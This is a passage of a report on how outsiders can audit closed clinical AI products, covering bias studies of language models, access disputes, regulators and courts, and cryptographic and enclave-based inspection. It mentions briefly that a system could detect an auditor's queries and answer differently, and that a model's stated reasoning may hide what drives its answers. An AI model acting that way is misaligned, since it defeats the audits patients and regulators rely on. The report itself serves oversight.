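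### Looking inside clinical language models

Researchers have recently tried similar methods on language models. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) examined two versions of Google's open Gemma 2 model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into thousands of features, ideally one for each recognisable concept.

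Researchers ran hospital discharge summaries through two models and looked for the internal features that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration. A paired test that changed only the stated race might have missed these associations.

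Ahsan and Wallace then increased this feature's activation and asked the models whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing a feature associated with white patients had little effect. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race, which supports Casper and colleagues' warning that a language model may not accurately explain its own decisions.

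This is better evidence than a probe provides, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the answers change. However, they amplified it artificially, so the experiment doesn't show how much the feature affects answers about an ordinary patient.

The feature was much less informative in more realistic tasks, such as judging from a hospital record whether a patient was at risk of a disease. The researchers ran a paired test by adding the patient's race to the text. This shifted the models' preference between "yes" and "no" in all five combinations of task and model, although one of the shifts favoured Black patients. The researchers then switched off every feature they had linked to race, and the preference changed by less than 3%. The paired test had detected a bias that the internal tool could not explain. Instructing the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the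 gap in four of the five combinations.

The names researchers give features can also mislead an auditor. A public database described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, for safety failures on 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a drug interaction or a suicide risk. The model flagged only 65 of the hazards, a sensitivity of 45%, but a probe of its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it reports.

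That figure overstates what the probe showed. It subtracts a sensitivity from an AUC, and the two measure different things. The cases also came from two sources, which the probe may have learned to tell apart. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the source would have an AUC of about 0.83. The model probably encodes a good deal about hazards, but the study does not establish how much.

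Basu and colleagues also had little success repairing the errors. The best method corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Adjusting sparse autoencoder features changed nothing, although the researchers had found 3,695 associated with hazards. In a second model, built to make its concepts easy to inspect and change, adjusting the relevant concepts worked no better than adjusting random ones.

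Internals can still help explain a puzzling result from queries. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of answer format on three small open models. A probe could tell emergencies from other cases equally well whether the model had to choose a letter or write freely, but this information was weaker at the point where the model selected its letter. This suggests that the format mainly affects how the model selects an answer rather than how it processes the case, although the researchers do not rule out differences they did not measure.

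None of these language models was a commercial clinical product. An auditor of a closed product would need the vendor's weights, and perhaps months to build and check the tools. Basu and colleagues had to train their own sparse autoencoder because nobody had released one for their model.

### The dispute over access

Cen and Alur regard query access as the minimum because it lets an auditor test the finished model. The same training data or methods can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor who sees only the data or methods can find warning signs but cannot determine what the product does. Query access also lets an auditor run the same test on rival products and new versions, and test situations that have not yet occurred.

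Cen and Alur are cautious about giving auditors more access. The more an auditor can see, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the product, which could hurt the company's competitive position or help an attacker. Safeguards can reduce that risk. Cen and Alur also accept that queries don't reveal a developer's intentions or how to correct a fault.

Casper and colleagues object that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and that the results depend on which ones they choose. A provider who recognised an auditor's queries could also answer them differently from ordinary ones. With white-box access, the auditor can search more efficiently, test parts of the system separately and trace an error to its source.

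The two positions are compatible, because a test can be necessary without being sufficient. Which one gives better guidance depends on the question.

### Fairness questions

Cen and Alur have the stronger case on whether a product treats groups differently. If a sepsis model misses 60% of cases in one group and 20% in another, the difference matters to patients regardless of what the weights contain. An auditor with enough local cases can measure that difference, then use a paired test to determine whether a stated characteristic contributes to it.

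Cen and Alur's comparison of audits to statistical tests also applies to uncertain results. An auditor can presume either that a product complies with a standard or that it does not, and keep that presumption until the evidence shows otherwise. If the auditor presumes compliance, ChatGPT Health would pass the race test described above, because 19 errors against 16 do not prove bias. If the auditor presumes noncompliance, it would fail, because the result is also compatible with a large bias. Presuming noncompliance gives a vendor a reason to provide more data, while presuming compliance rewards it for providing less. The best way to find out whether the product is biased would be a larger test, which would not require the model's weights.

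White-box access helps more when the auditor wants to know why a gap exists, particularly if the product takes images or relies on proxies. Even then, outside-the-box information may be more useful, as it was for the algorithm that predicted costs.

### Rare failures

Queries are much weaker at finding rare failures. Suppose a product makes a dangerous error in one case out of 10,000. An auditor who submits 1,000 randomly chosen cases has only about a 10% chance of seeing the error, and would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance. Even if all 1,000 answers are right, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 errors in a million patients.

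Gradients make the search more efficient. An auditor can use them to look for the smallest pixel change that makes an image-reading model classify a cancer as healthy tissue. Finding such a change with queries alone could take a great many submissions. Casper and colleagues add that an auditor can alter the activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger through the input.

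These methods can also find failures that would never happen in a clinic. A pattern of altered pixels is a concern if someone might tamper with images, but it does not show how often the product will miss a cancer in ordinary mammograms. The auditor still needs a large, representative set of cases to measure that.

Well-chosen queries can reveal failures that random ones would probably miss. ChatGPT Health should display a crisis-line notice when a user may be at risk of suicide. Because Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote every case both with and without test results, they found that the notice for a patient who had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method appeared in all 16 versions without test results and in none of the 16 with them. They could not tell whether the language model or a separate filter was responsible, but access to the system's components could answer that question.

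White-box access cannot rule out dangerous failures either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to analyse large models thoroughly. An auditor with both kinds of access could use the internals to find suspicious inputs, then submit realistic versions of them to the complete product to see whether the failure would reach a patient.

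## Access compelled by regulators, courts and public-records law

Regulators and courts can legally force a vendor to hand over test results, training data and sometimes source code that it could refuse to show an academic. The officials, lawyers and experts who receive this material usually have to keep it confidential, so the public learns only what they are allowed to publish.

Several of the best-known cases involve software that insurers use to decide whether to pay for care. This software falls outside this report's definition of closed clinical AI because it does not treat patients. But a refusal to pay can stop a treatment, and outsiders face much the same secrecy when they try to find out how the software works.

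### What the FDA receives and what it may publish

Most companies that want to sell an AI medical device in the United States file a 510(k) submission, in which they argue that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Makers of the riskiest devices need premarket approval instead, and must show directly that the device is safe and effective. In both cases the FDA receives a description of the software, test results and the proposed labelling.

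This is outside-the-box access, though the developers in the Duke interviews had never known the agency to ask for complete training data. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card and an example public summary that contains one. If companies followed it, outsiders would see more. But the FDA has put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority guidance.

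eCFR's *Confidentiality of information* and *Confidentiality of data and information in a premarket approval application (PMA) file* set different rules on publication for the two kinds of file.

| | 510(k) submission | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA publishes | A summary of safety and effectiveness data, within 30 days of clearance | A detailed summary of the evidence behind its decision |
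| What outsiders can request | Much of the rest of the file, minus exempt material | Test protocols, complaints and correspondence, minus exempt material |
| What stays confidential | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | The same, plus most unpublished safety and effectiveness data while the approval stands |

The unpublished data in a premarket approval file can become available if the company abandons the application or the FDA withdraws its approval, as long as the data are not trade secrets. An auditor may therefore find it easier to get the full test results for a product that has left the market than for one that hospitals are using.

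A company filing a 510(k) may promise to send its submission to anyone who asks in writing, instead of writing a public summary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the copy must include any adverse information, but the company leaves out patient identifiers, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The copy could be far more useful to an auditor than a two-page summary, although the company makes the first decision about what to remove.

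Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA cannot release trade secrets or confidential commercial information, and a company can mark the parts of its submission it considers exempt from disclosure. The redactions in the public summary for ContaCT, the stroke software, appear to cover such information.

### Software that never reaches the FDA

Congress put some decision-support software beyond the FDA's reach in the Cures Act of 2016. Software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

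- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A company that concludes its product meets all four criteria can sell it without filing anything, so the FDA has no file for anyone to request. McNair and Price (2022), in *Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, note that the agency can still regulate such software if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

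An image reader such as Transpara fails the first criterion. A sepsis alert would normally fail the fourth because, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. This guidance states the agency's view of the law and does not bind companies.

The FDA issued the guidance in January 2026 without asking for public comment, loosening its approach to risk scores. The 2022 version had treated any score for a specific disease as the output of a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the new version gives several examples of risk scores the agency will choose not to regulate. One predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem in the next 24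 hours, it would still need FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the guidance does not specify the cutoff between those two examples.

Instead of reviewing the software, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling list the inputs, summarise how the algorithm works, describe the data behind it and report validation results, including any patient groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. The recommendation applies to software "whether or not it is proprietary". A hospital that loses its model cards when the federal requirement ends in December 2026 could ask for this material instead.

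It would be a weaker substitute. The list does not single out the label the model learned to predict, which explained the racial bias in the cost algorithm. The explanation is for the clinicians who use the product, so an independent researcher may never see it. No regulator checks it before sale. Gonzalez and Newberger read the 2026 text as asking for less detail than the 2022 version and expect companies with proprietary technology to welcome the change.

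### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

A federal rule, 45 CFR 92.210, bars hospitals and other healthcare organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through their use of tools that support decisions about patients. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find. Both duties took effect in May 2025.

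The rule binds the hospital but gives it no right to inspect the vendor's model. If a hospital learns that its sepsis score uses age and asks the vendor for the score's sensitivity in each age group, the vendor can refuse unless the contract obliges it to answer. The hospital can still measure sensitivity by age group itself by linking its stored scores to outcomes, and a regulator would probably count that as a reasonable effort.

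The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, can demand a hospital's records, and the hospital cannot refuse on grounds of confidentiality. If only the vendor has the information and will not provide it, the hospital must certify this and describe how it tried to get the information. The office can therefore easily get the hospital's own audits, but it will struggle to get the model's internals unless the vendor also receives federal money. A hospital that expects such a request has good reason to put a disclosure clause in its next vendor contract.

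The duty to look for risky tools also depends on their inputs, so a hospital can miss a biased tool. A hospital that searched its software for race as an input would have overlooked the biased cost algorithm, even though the general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

### European powers on paper

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets public authorities see much more than a vendor would normally show a customer. Article 74 gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk AI system's documentation and to the data used to train, validate and test it. They can also get the source code on a reasoned request, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies with the Act and have already tried testing the system with the data and documents, or shown that such tests are not enough.

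The EU AI Act's annex on pre-sale assessments lets a notified body ask for the trained model and its relevant parameters as a last resort. This provision for white-box access also covers medical devices.

Article 77 of the EU AI Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain the documentation they need for their work. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. But the article covers only the uses listed in Annex III. In healthcare, these include triaging emergency patients, setting health insurance prices and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. An equality commission could therefore request a test of an emergency triage tool, but not of ordinary software that reads mammograms.

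Article 78 requires everyone who receives information this way to protect trade secrets, including source code, and limits authorities to requesting what is strictly necessary. None of these articles gives a university team its own access, so the team would have to persuade an authority to investigate and then rely on whatever the authority published.

Authorities cannot yet use most of these powers on clinical AI. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2027 for medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Products already on the market by then will mostly be exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

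Medical devices may also leave this part of the Act, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to a list of products to which most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly. Device makers had complained that they had to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules. If the proposal becomes law in that form, access to a device's training data would depend mainly on the medical device regulations and any AI requirements the Commission added to them. Those regulations already let national authorities inspect manufacturers and demand their documents, but they have no provision specifically for training data or model weights.

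In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can serve a notice requiring a company to provide information about a device. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with selected developers to find out how to test their products. British freedom-of-information law protects trade secrets, but a public authority must release them if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in secrecy. American federal law doesn't require this weighing for trade secrets.

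### Permission in stages in Utah

A regulator can also make access a condition of letting a product onto the market. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the terms in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician must approve each of the first 100 prescriptions before the patient gets it. Up to the 500th prescription, a physician then reviews each decision after it is made, and from then on only a weekly sample.

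The reviewers see what the software decided for real patients, which is close to stored-score access, and they don't need the model's internals. But even if all of the first 100 prescriptions are right, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%. After 500 correct prescriptions, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That much checking seems proportionate for acne creams, where most mistakes would be minor and reversible, but it would be far too weak for a drug that could kill one patient in 500.

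The stages provide even less evidence about fairness. If 40 of the first 500 patients had dark skin, on which inflammation can be harder to see, the software could get all 40 cases right and still have a true error rate of about 7% in that group. The weekly sample would slowly add evidence, provided the reviewers recorded skin tone and the software's version.

### The hallucination rate that Texas questioned

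State attorneys general can investigate a vendor for misleading its customers. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software used a language model to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four large Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the attorney general's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate.

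Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to define any such figures it advertised, explain how it had calculated them, and tell customers about harmful uses of its products. The settlement did not make the company's tests public, so outsiders still could not work out the real error rate.

The claim was also very hard to prove. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, an auditor would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one clinician. A hospital could have seen reason to doubt the claim without any access to the product.

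The case is useful mainly because the attorney general could challenge the company's advertising without relying on medical device law. He did not have to show that the software had harmed a patient or that the FDA should have reviewed it. But this approach works only when a vendor makes a claim precise enough to be false.

### Discovery in the UnitedHealth case

During discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents that are relevant to the claims and proportionate to what is at stake. Trade secrecy does not excuse a company from discovery, but a judge can limit who sees the material, often to the other side's lawyers and experts.

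UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces such demands over nH Predict. The software compares a patient leaving hospital with past patients and estimates how long they will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023, families of people in the company's Medicare Advantage plans (private insurance that replaces traditional Medicare) sued in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off care that doctors considered necessary. The company says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

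Reports of the case often mention a 90% error rate. The complaint based this figure on the share of denials reversed on appeal, but it also stated that only about 0.2% of members appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no evidence on whether the other 9,980 were correct. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the software's true error rate could be far lower than 90%, though the reversals are still a good reason to investigate.

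In February 2025, the judge in the families' lawsuit against UnitedHealth dismissed most of the claims but let two continue, both based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealth had told members in the plan documents that clinicians would make coverage decisions, so the families may be able to show that it broke that promise by letting software decide. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of internal documents about the software.

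The surviving claims determine what this access can reveal. The families need to show how UnitedHealth's staff used nH Predict's estimates, so instructions to employees may matter more than the model's weights. An auditor would want to know whether nH Predict underestimates the needs of older or poorer patients, but the court may never have to decide that. If the parties settle, the documents will probably stay confidential.

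Congress obtained some related information sooner. *Refusal of Recovery*, an October 2024 Senate subcommittee report based on internal records from three insurers, found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with greater automation, but the figures do not show how much of the increase the software caused.

### California's power to inspect insurers' tools

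California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires health insurers to open the software they use to decide whether care is medically necessary to inspection by the state departments that regulate them. The software must consider the individual patient's history and circumstances, must not rely solely on group data, and must not discriminate. Only a physician or another qualified professional may deny care on medical grounds.

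That is a stronger right than any federal regulator has over a hospital's risk score, but the statute does not specify whether an inspector may submit test cases or examine the weights, and it does not require the state to publish the findings. An insurer that licenses its tool from another company may not have the internals to show.

The law also leaves out many patients. Federal law generally prevents states from regulating Medicare Advantage coverage or the health plans that large employers fund themselves, so California could not use SB 1120 to inspect nH Predict's role in the Minnesota case. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes a White House framework that asks Congress to override many state AI laws, which could further reduce California's power.

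### An individual's right to an explanation

In Europe, a person affected by an automated decision can sometimes demand an explanation. Case C-203/22 began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which cited trade secrecy when the customer asked how the assessment worked.

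In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might help to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. Such an explanation resembles a paired test on a single person and reveals something about the model without disclosing its weights.

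A company that believes the explanation would expose a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The court held that a national law cannot settle the matter in advance by always putting trade secrets first.

The ruling would help few patients directly, because it concerns fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. When a radiologist reads a mammogram with the help of software, a human makes the decision. The EU court has held in another case that a score can itself count as the decision if someone else relies on it heavily, so the ruling might cover a hospital that automatically refused appointments to low-scoring patients. Even then, a single explanation would not show whether the software treated women worse than men, and someone would have to collect many explanations or test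 the product directly to find out.

### What freedom-of-information law exempts

Anyone can request records from a US federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), without giving a reason. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that it got from someone else. Under FOIA, courts treat information as a trade secret only if it relates to making or processing a product, which is a narrower definition than they use in disputes between companies. But the second category is broad enough to cover what that definition leaves out.

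The Supreme Court further broadened the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). Courts had previously asked whether disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A vendor's unpublished error rates could easily meet that test.

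The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt part. It normally asks the company for its views first, and the company can sue to stop the release. FOIA covers only records that the agency has, so a requester cannot use it to get weights or bias tests that a vendor never gave the government.

### The WISeR records

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, launched a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Doctors there must either request advance approval for 13 services, including certain spinal injections and implanted nerve stimulators, or face a review before Medicare pays. Six companies use AI to help assess the requests. TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists them as Cohere Health, Genzeon, Humata Health, Innovaccer, Virtix Health and Zyter. The companies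 can earn up to 20% of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group.

EFF's *FOIA Request* (2026), sent on 29 January, asked for the companies' contracts and any tests of their technology for accuracy, bias, explainability and hallucinations. CMS acknowledged the request in February but had released nothing when EFF sued in March, as Healthcare Dive reported. The lawsuit seeks only records and does not ask the court to stop the pilot, as Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* points out.

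The suit produced two large releases.

| Release | Main contents |
|---|---|
| September 2026, about 1,000 pages | Agreements with the six companies, CMS's internal plan, a guide to audits and quality measures, status reports and doctors' complaints |
| October 2026, more than 800 pages | CMS's letters to four of the companies, some replies, 66 companies' applications, and contracts for evaluating and monitoring the pilot |

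In the September records, EFF found that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months and that Virtix denied more than it approved. Companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request had waited 83 days. CMS had described its quality scores as a safeguard against improper denials, yet a low score reduces a company's payment rate by only 5% to 10%.

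The October letters show that CMS was questioning its contractors within weeks of the launch. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting decision letters, and that CMS told Virtix its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether the company was following the pilot's guidance. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. The letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed.

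EFF's list of the main records released includes no model internals and no tests for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. The list does not cover every page, and the 66 applications may describe the technology, but a company applying for a contract has an incentive to describe it favourably. EFF still believes that little is known about how the algorithms work or what data the companies trained them on. The missing tests may be exempt from disclosure or awaiting release, or CMS may never have had them.

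CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay, so a high denial rate could reflect the software, the clinicians or the requests themselves. In its October analysis, EFF asks whether those clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software, according to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026). To answer that, an auditor would need the software's recommendation in each case, the clinician's decision and the time between them.

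Comparisons between states could also be misleading. Before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software for Ohio was unfinished and not fully tested, and that the company would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Ohio's early approval rate would therefore not measure how well Innovaccer's AI worked.

CMS could investigate much of this without the companies' trade secrets. It has Medicare patients' ages, races, diagnoses and past claims, and it can require the companies to report their decisions. Its evaluators could link the two to check whether equally ill patients in different groups were denied at different rates. They could also have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

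## Confidential and cryptographic ways to inspect a closed model

Most auditors cannot legally compel a vendor to give them access, so they need an arrangement that keeps the vendor's weights from leaking. They also have their own secrets to protect, such as unpublished test cases and patients' records. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of proprietary AI has to protect both sides. Several methods now do this to some extent, and they differ mainly in whom the auditor has to trust.

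### Supervised inspection

The simplest method needs little new technology. The auditor signs a nondisclosure agreement, goes to the developer's office and works on a secured computer that holds the model. The auditor can run any white-box test there but leaves with only the results. Casper and colleagues cite nuclear inspection as a precedent, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities in person. They add that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to pass secrets to competitors, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

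This gives the auditor the deepest view, but the auditor must trust the developer to load the model that customers use. If a hospital has an on-premise copy, the auditor could compare its hash with that of the model the developer loaded. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. With hosted software, the auditor has no second copy to compare. The main expense is staff time, including that of the vendor's engineers. The NDA, like a hospital's licence, should let the auditor publish error rates.

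Auditors can do similar work remotely through a restricted interface. The developer gives the auditor a mock model and mock data to write a test with, then runs the finished test on the real model and returns only the results. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, uses a similar procedure in its PySyft library. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes how a researcher proposes a question remotely and the model's owner approves it.

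The developer has good reason to review each request, because harmless-looking results can reveal the model's weights. Duke's readmission model, for example, is a weighted sum of its variables. An auditor who could set the variables freely and see the exact total could set them all to zero, then change one at a time to 1. Each change in the total would equal one weight, so 51 queries would reveal a model with 50 variables. But a developer could reject an embarrassing test by calling it a security risk. Casper and colleagues suggest having someone else settle disputes about particular requests.

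Outsiders can use the same approach to learn something about the training data. EleutherAI, a research group, and OpenMined showed that outside evaluators could query a non-public training dataset without access to the model or the sensitive data. In the English eye-screening trial, researchers could have used such a system to count how many of DRISTi's training images came from people over 75, or from Black patients. The answers might have helped explain its false positives. These methods come from work on general AI, though, and the vendors in the sepsis and eye-screening studies did not offer their auditors anything like them.

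### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read it. A hospital and the vendor of a sepsis model could use one as follows:

1. They agree on a program that runs the model on the hospital's charts and counts missed cases by age group. Both sides read its code.
2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a hash of the software inside with a key that cannot leave the chip. Both sides check this signature, which is called an attestation.
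3. The hospital sends its charts and the vendor sends its weights, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs and releases only the table of missed cases.

Besides querying the model, the program could train a probe on the model's activations and release only the probe's accuracy. The two sides still need to check the output, since a table cell that covers only one patient could reveal that patient's result.

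*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype and uses it to test Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The enclave signs a record that links the hashes of the model, test program and dataset to the result, and publishes it in a public log. In the design, a second enclave then serves users, and it loads a model only if its hash matches the one in the record. A hospital could therefore check that its staff were using the audited model. Stored scores and ordinary queries cannot establish this.

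The prototype was slow and expensive, mostly because its enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), though the enclave itself also roughly doubled the cost. A test with 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) would have taken about 38 hours and cost $14.50, compared with 21 minutes and $0.30 on a GPU without an enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model, which partly explains why it answered 51% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the uncompressed version. An audit of a compressed model may therefore understate how well the full product works.

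Newer enclaves include GPUs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which the enclave reduced speed by 2.9% when the machine handled 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it handled one. A risk score made of decision trees needs no GPU, so overhead should not be a serious obstacle to running one in an enclave.

Developers have also begun to use enclaves for proprietary models. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic and staff from the UK AI Safety Institute, which used an open model as a stand-in. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot with its own Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing group AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested the model with unreleased prompts.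 The testers could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, also plans to use OpenMined's software for evaluations and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

Gemini is a general-purpose model, so the pilot does not show how the method would work with a hospital's records. Using an enclave also requires trusting the hardware maker instead of the vendor. An attacker who found a flaw in the chip might read the secrets or forge an attestation. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that enclaves still need better protection against people with unsupervised physical access to the machine. This concern is relevant to the Gemini pilot because it ran on Google's own cloud. A clinical audit would be more convincing on a machine owned by neither the vendor nor the hospital.

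### Sending the model to several hospitals

In federated evaluation, several hospitals each test the same model on their own patients' data. The best-known medical system for this is MedPerf, an open-source platform from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking consortium. A committee defines the task and supplies programs that prepare the data and calculate the results. Each hospital puts its records in the agreed format, downloads the model in a container and runs it locally, so the records never leave the hospital. It then reviews the results and decides whether to send them to the central server.

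*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris et al., 2023) reports MedPerf tests of 41 models at 32 healthcare organisations on six continents. The models outlined brain tumours on scans and came from a research competition, so their makers had less to protect than a commercial vendor would.

The method is particularly useful for small groups of patients. At Tufts, the sepsis model's 35% sensitivity in patients under 34 came from only 54 cases, so the true figure could be about 13 percentage points higher or lower. If ten similar hospitals combined their counts, the margin would shrink to about 4 points. This works only if the hospitals define sepsis the same way and use the same model weights and threshold. If each hospital trains the model on its own patients, as many of Epic's customers do, the combined figure is an average across different models.

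The auditor must trust each hospital to prepare its data properly and report honestly. The vendor also takes a risk, because a hospital's administrator may be able to open the container. The vendor can rely on a contract, encrypt the weights or ask each hospital to run the model in an enclave. Preparing the data takes most of the effort, and small hospitals may have no one to do it and could be left out.

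### Proving a fairness claim

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, apply such proofs to fairness. One measure they discuss, called equal opportunity, is the gap in sensitivity between two groups:

gap = | P(alert given sepsis, group A) − P(alert given sepsis, group B) |

Suppose a vendor wants to prove to a hospital that this gap is at most five percentage points, without showing its weights.

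1. The vendor combines its weights, its threshold and a long random number, calculates a hash of them and publishes it. This is a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work back from it to the weights, and the vendor cannot later find different weights that match it.
2. The hospital supplies the charts of 400 patients who had sepsis, 200 in each group. Patients without sepsis are unnecessary because sensitivity ignores them. The vendor has to commit before it sees the charts, or it could adjust the model to fit them.
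3. The vendor runs the model privately. It catches 160 cases in group A and 152 in group B, so the sensitivities are 80% and 76%.
4. The vendor writes the whole calculation as equations. They require that the weights match the commitment, that each score follows from the weights and the chart, and that an alert occurs exactly when the score reaches the threshold. The last equation compares the groups without division: |160 × 200 − 152 × 200| must be no more than 0.05 × 200 × 200. Since 1,600 is less than 2,000, the claim is true.
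5. The vendor produces a proof that all the equations hold, and the hospital's computer checks it.

Many proof systems encode the calculation as polynomials, which makes checking it much quicker than repeating it. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the vendor changed one step, its polynomial would no longer match the correct one, and comparing them at a random point would almost certainly reveal the difference. With a degree of one million and 2<sup>100</sup> possible points, the vendor's chance of passing a single comparison would be about 1 in 10<sup>24</sup>. The vendor adds random values to hide the weights.

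The hospital learns that the gap is at most five points, but not that the counts were 160 and 152. It would do better to ask for the counts too, because a model that caught only 20% of cases in both groups would also satisfy the claim, and disclosing two totals would reveal almost nothing about the weights.

With the proof, the hospital no longer has to trust the vendor's computation or a chip maker. The proof keeps the model secret, but the vendor still sees the patients' charts, so the hospital would have to remove identifying details before sending them.

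### What a valid proof leaves open

The proof gives exact results for these 400 patients but is much less informative about future patients. With 200 cases per group, a measured gap of four points is compatible with a true gap of about 12 points, or with slightly better sensitivity in group B. The hospital would need thousands of cases to rule out a true gap above five points.

The data may also be poor. If the hospital used billing codes to identify sepsis, for example, the vendor could correctly prove a claim about the wrong patients. If the vendor chose the data, it could pick a set on which the model did well.

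Zhang and colleagues' system calculates an upper limit on a model's unfairness from its secret weights and summary figures for each group, such as the average and range of each input. The limit applies to any population that fits those figures, so it doesn't depend on a particular test set. However, they derived it for logistic regression and fully connected neural networks, and the Epic Sepsis Model's decision trees would need different mathematics. The limit can also be well above the real gap between groups because it covers so many possible populations.

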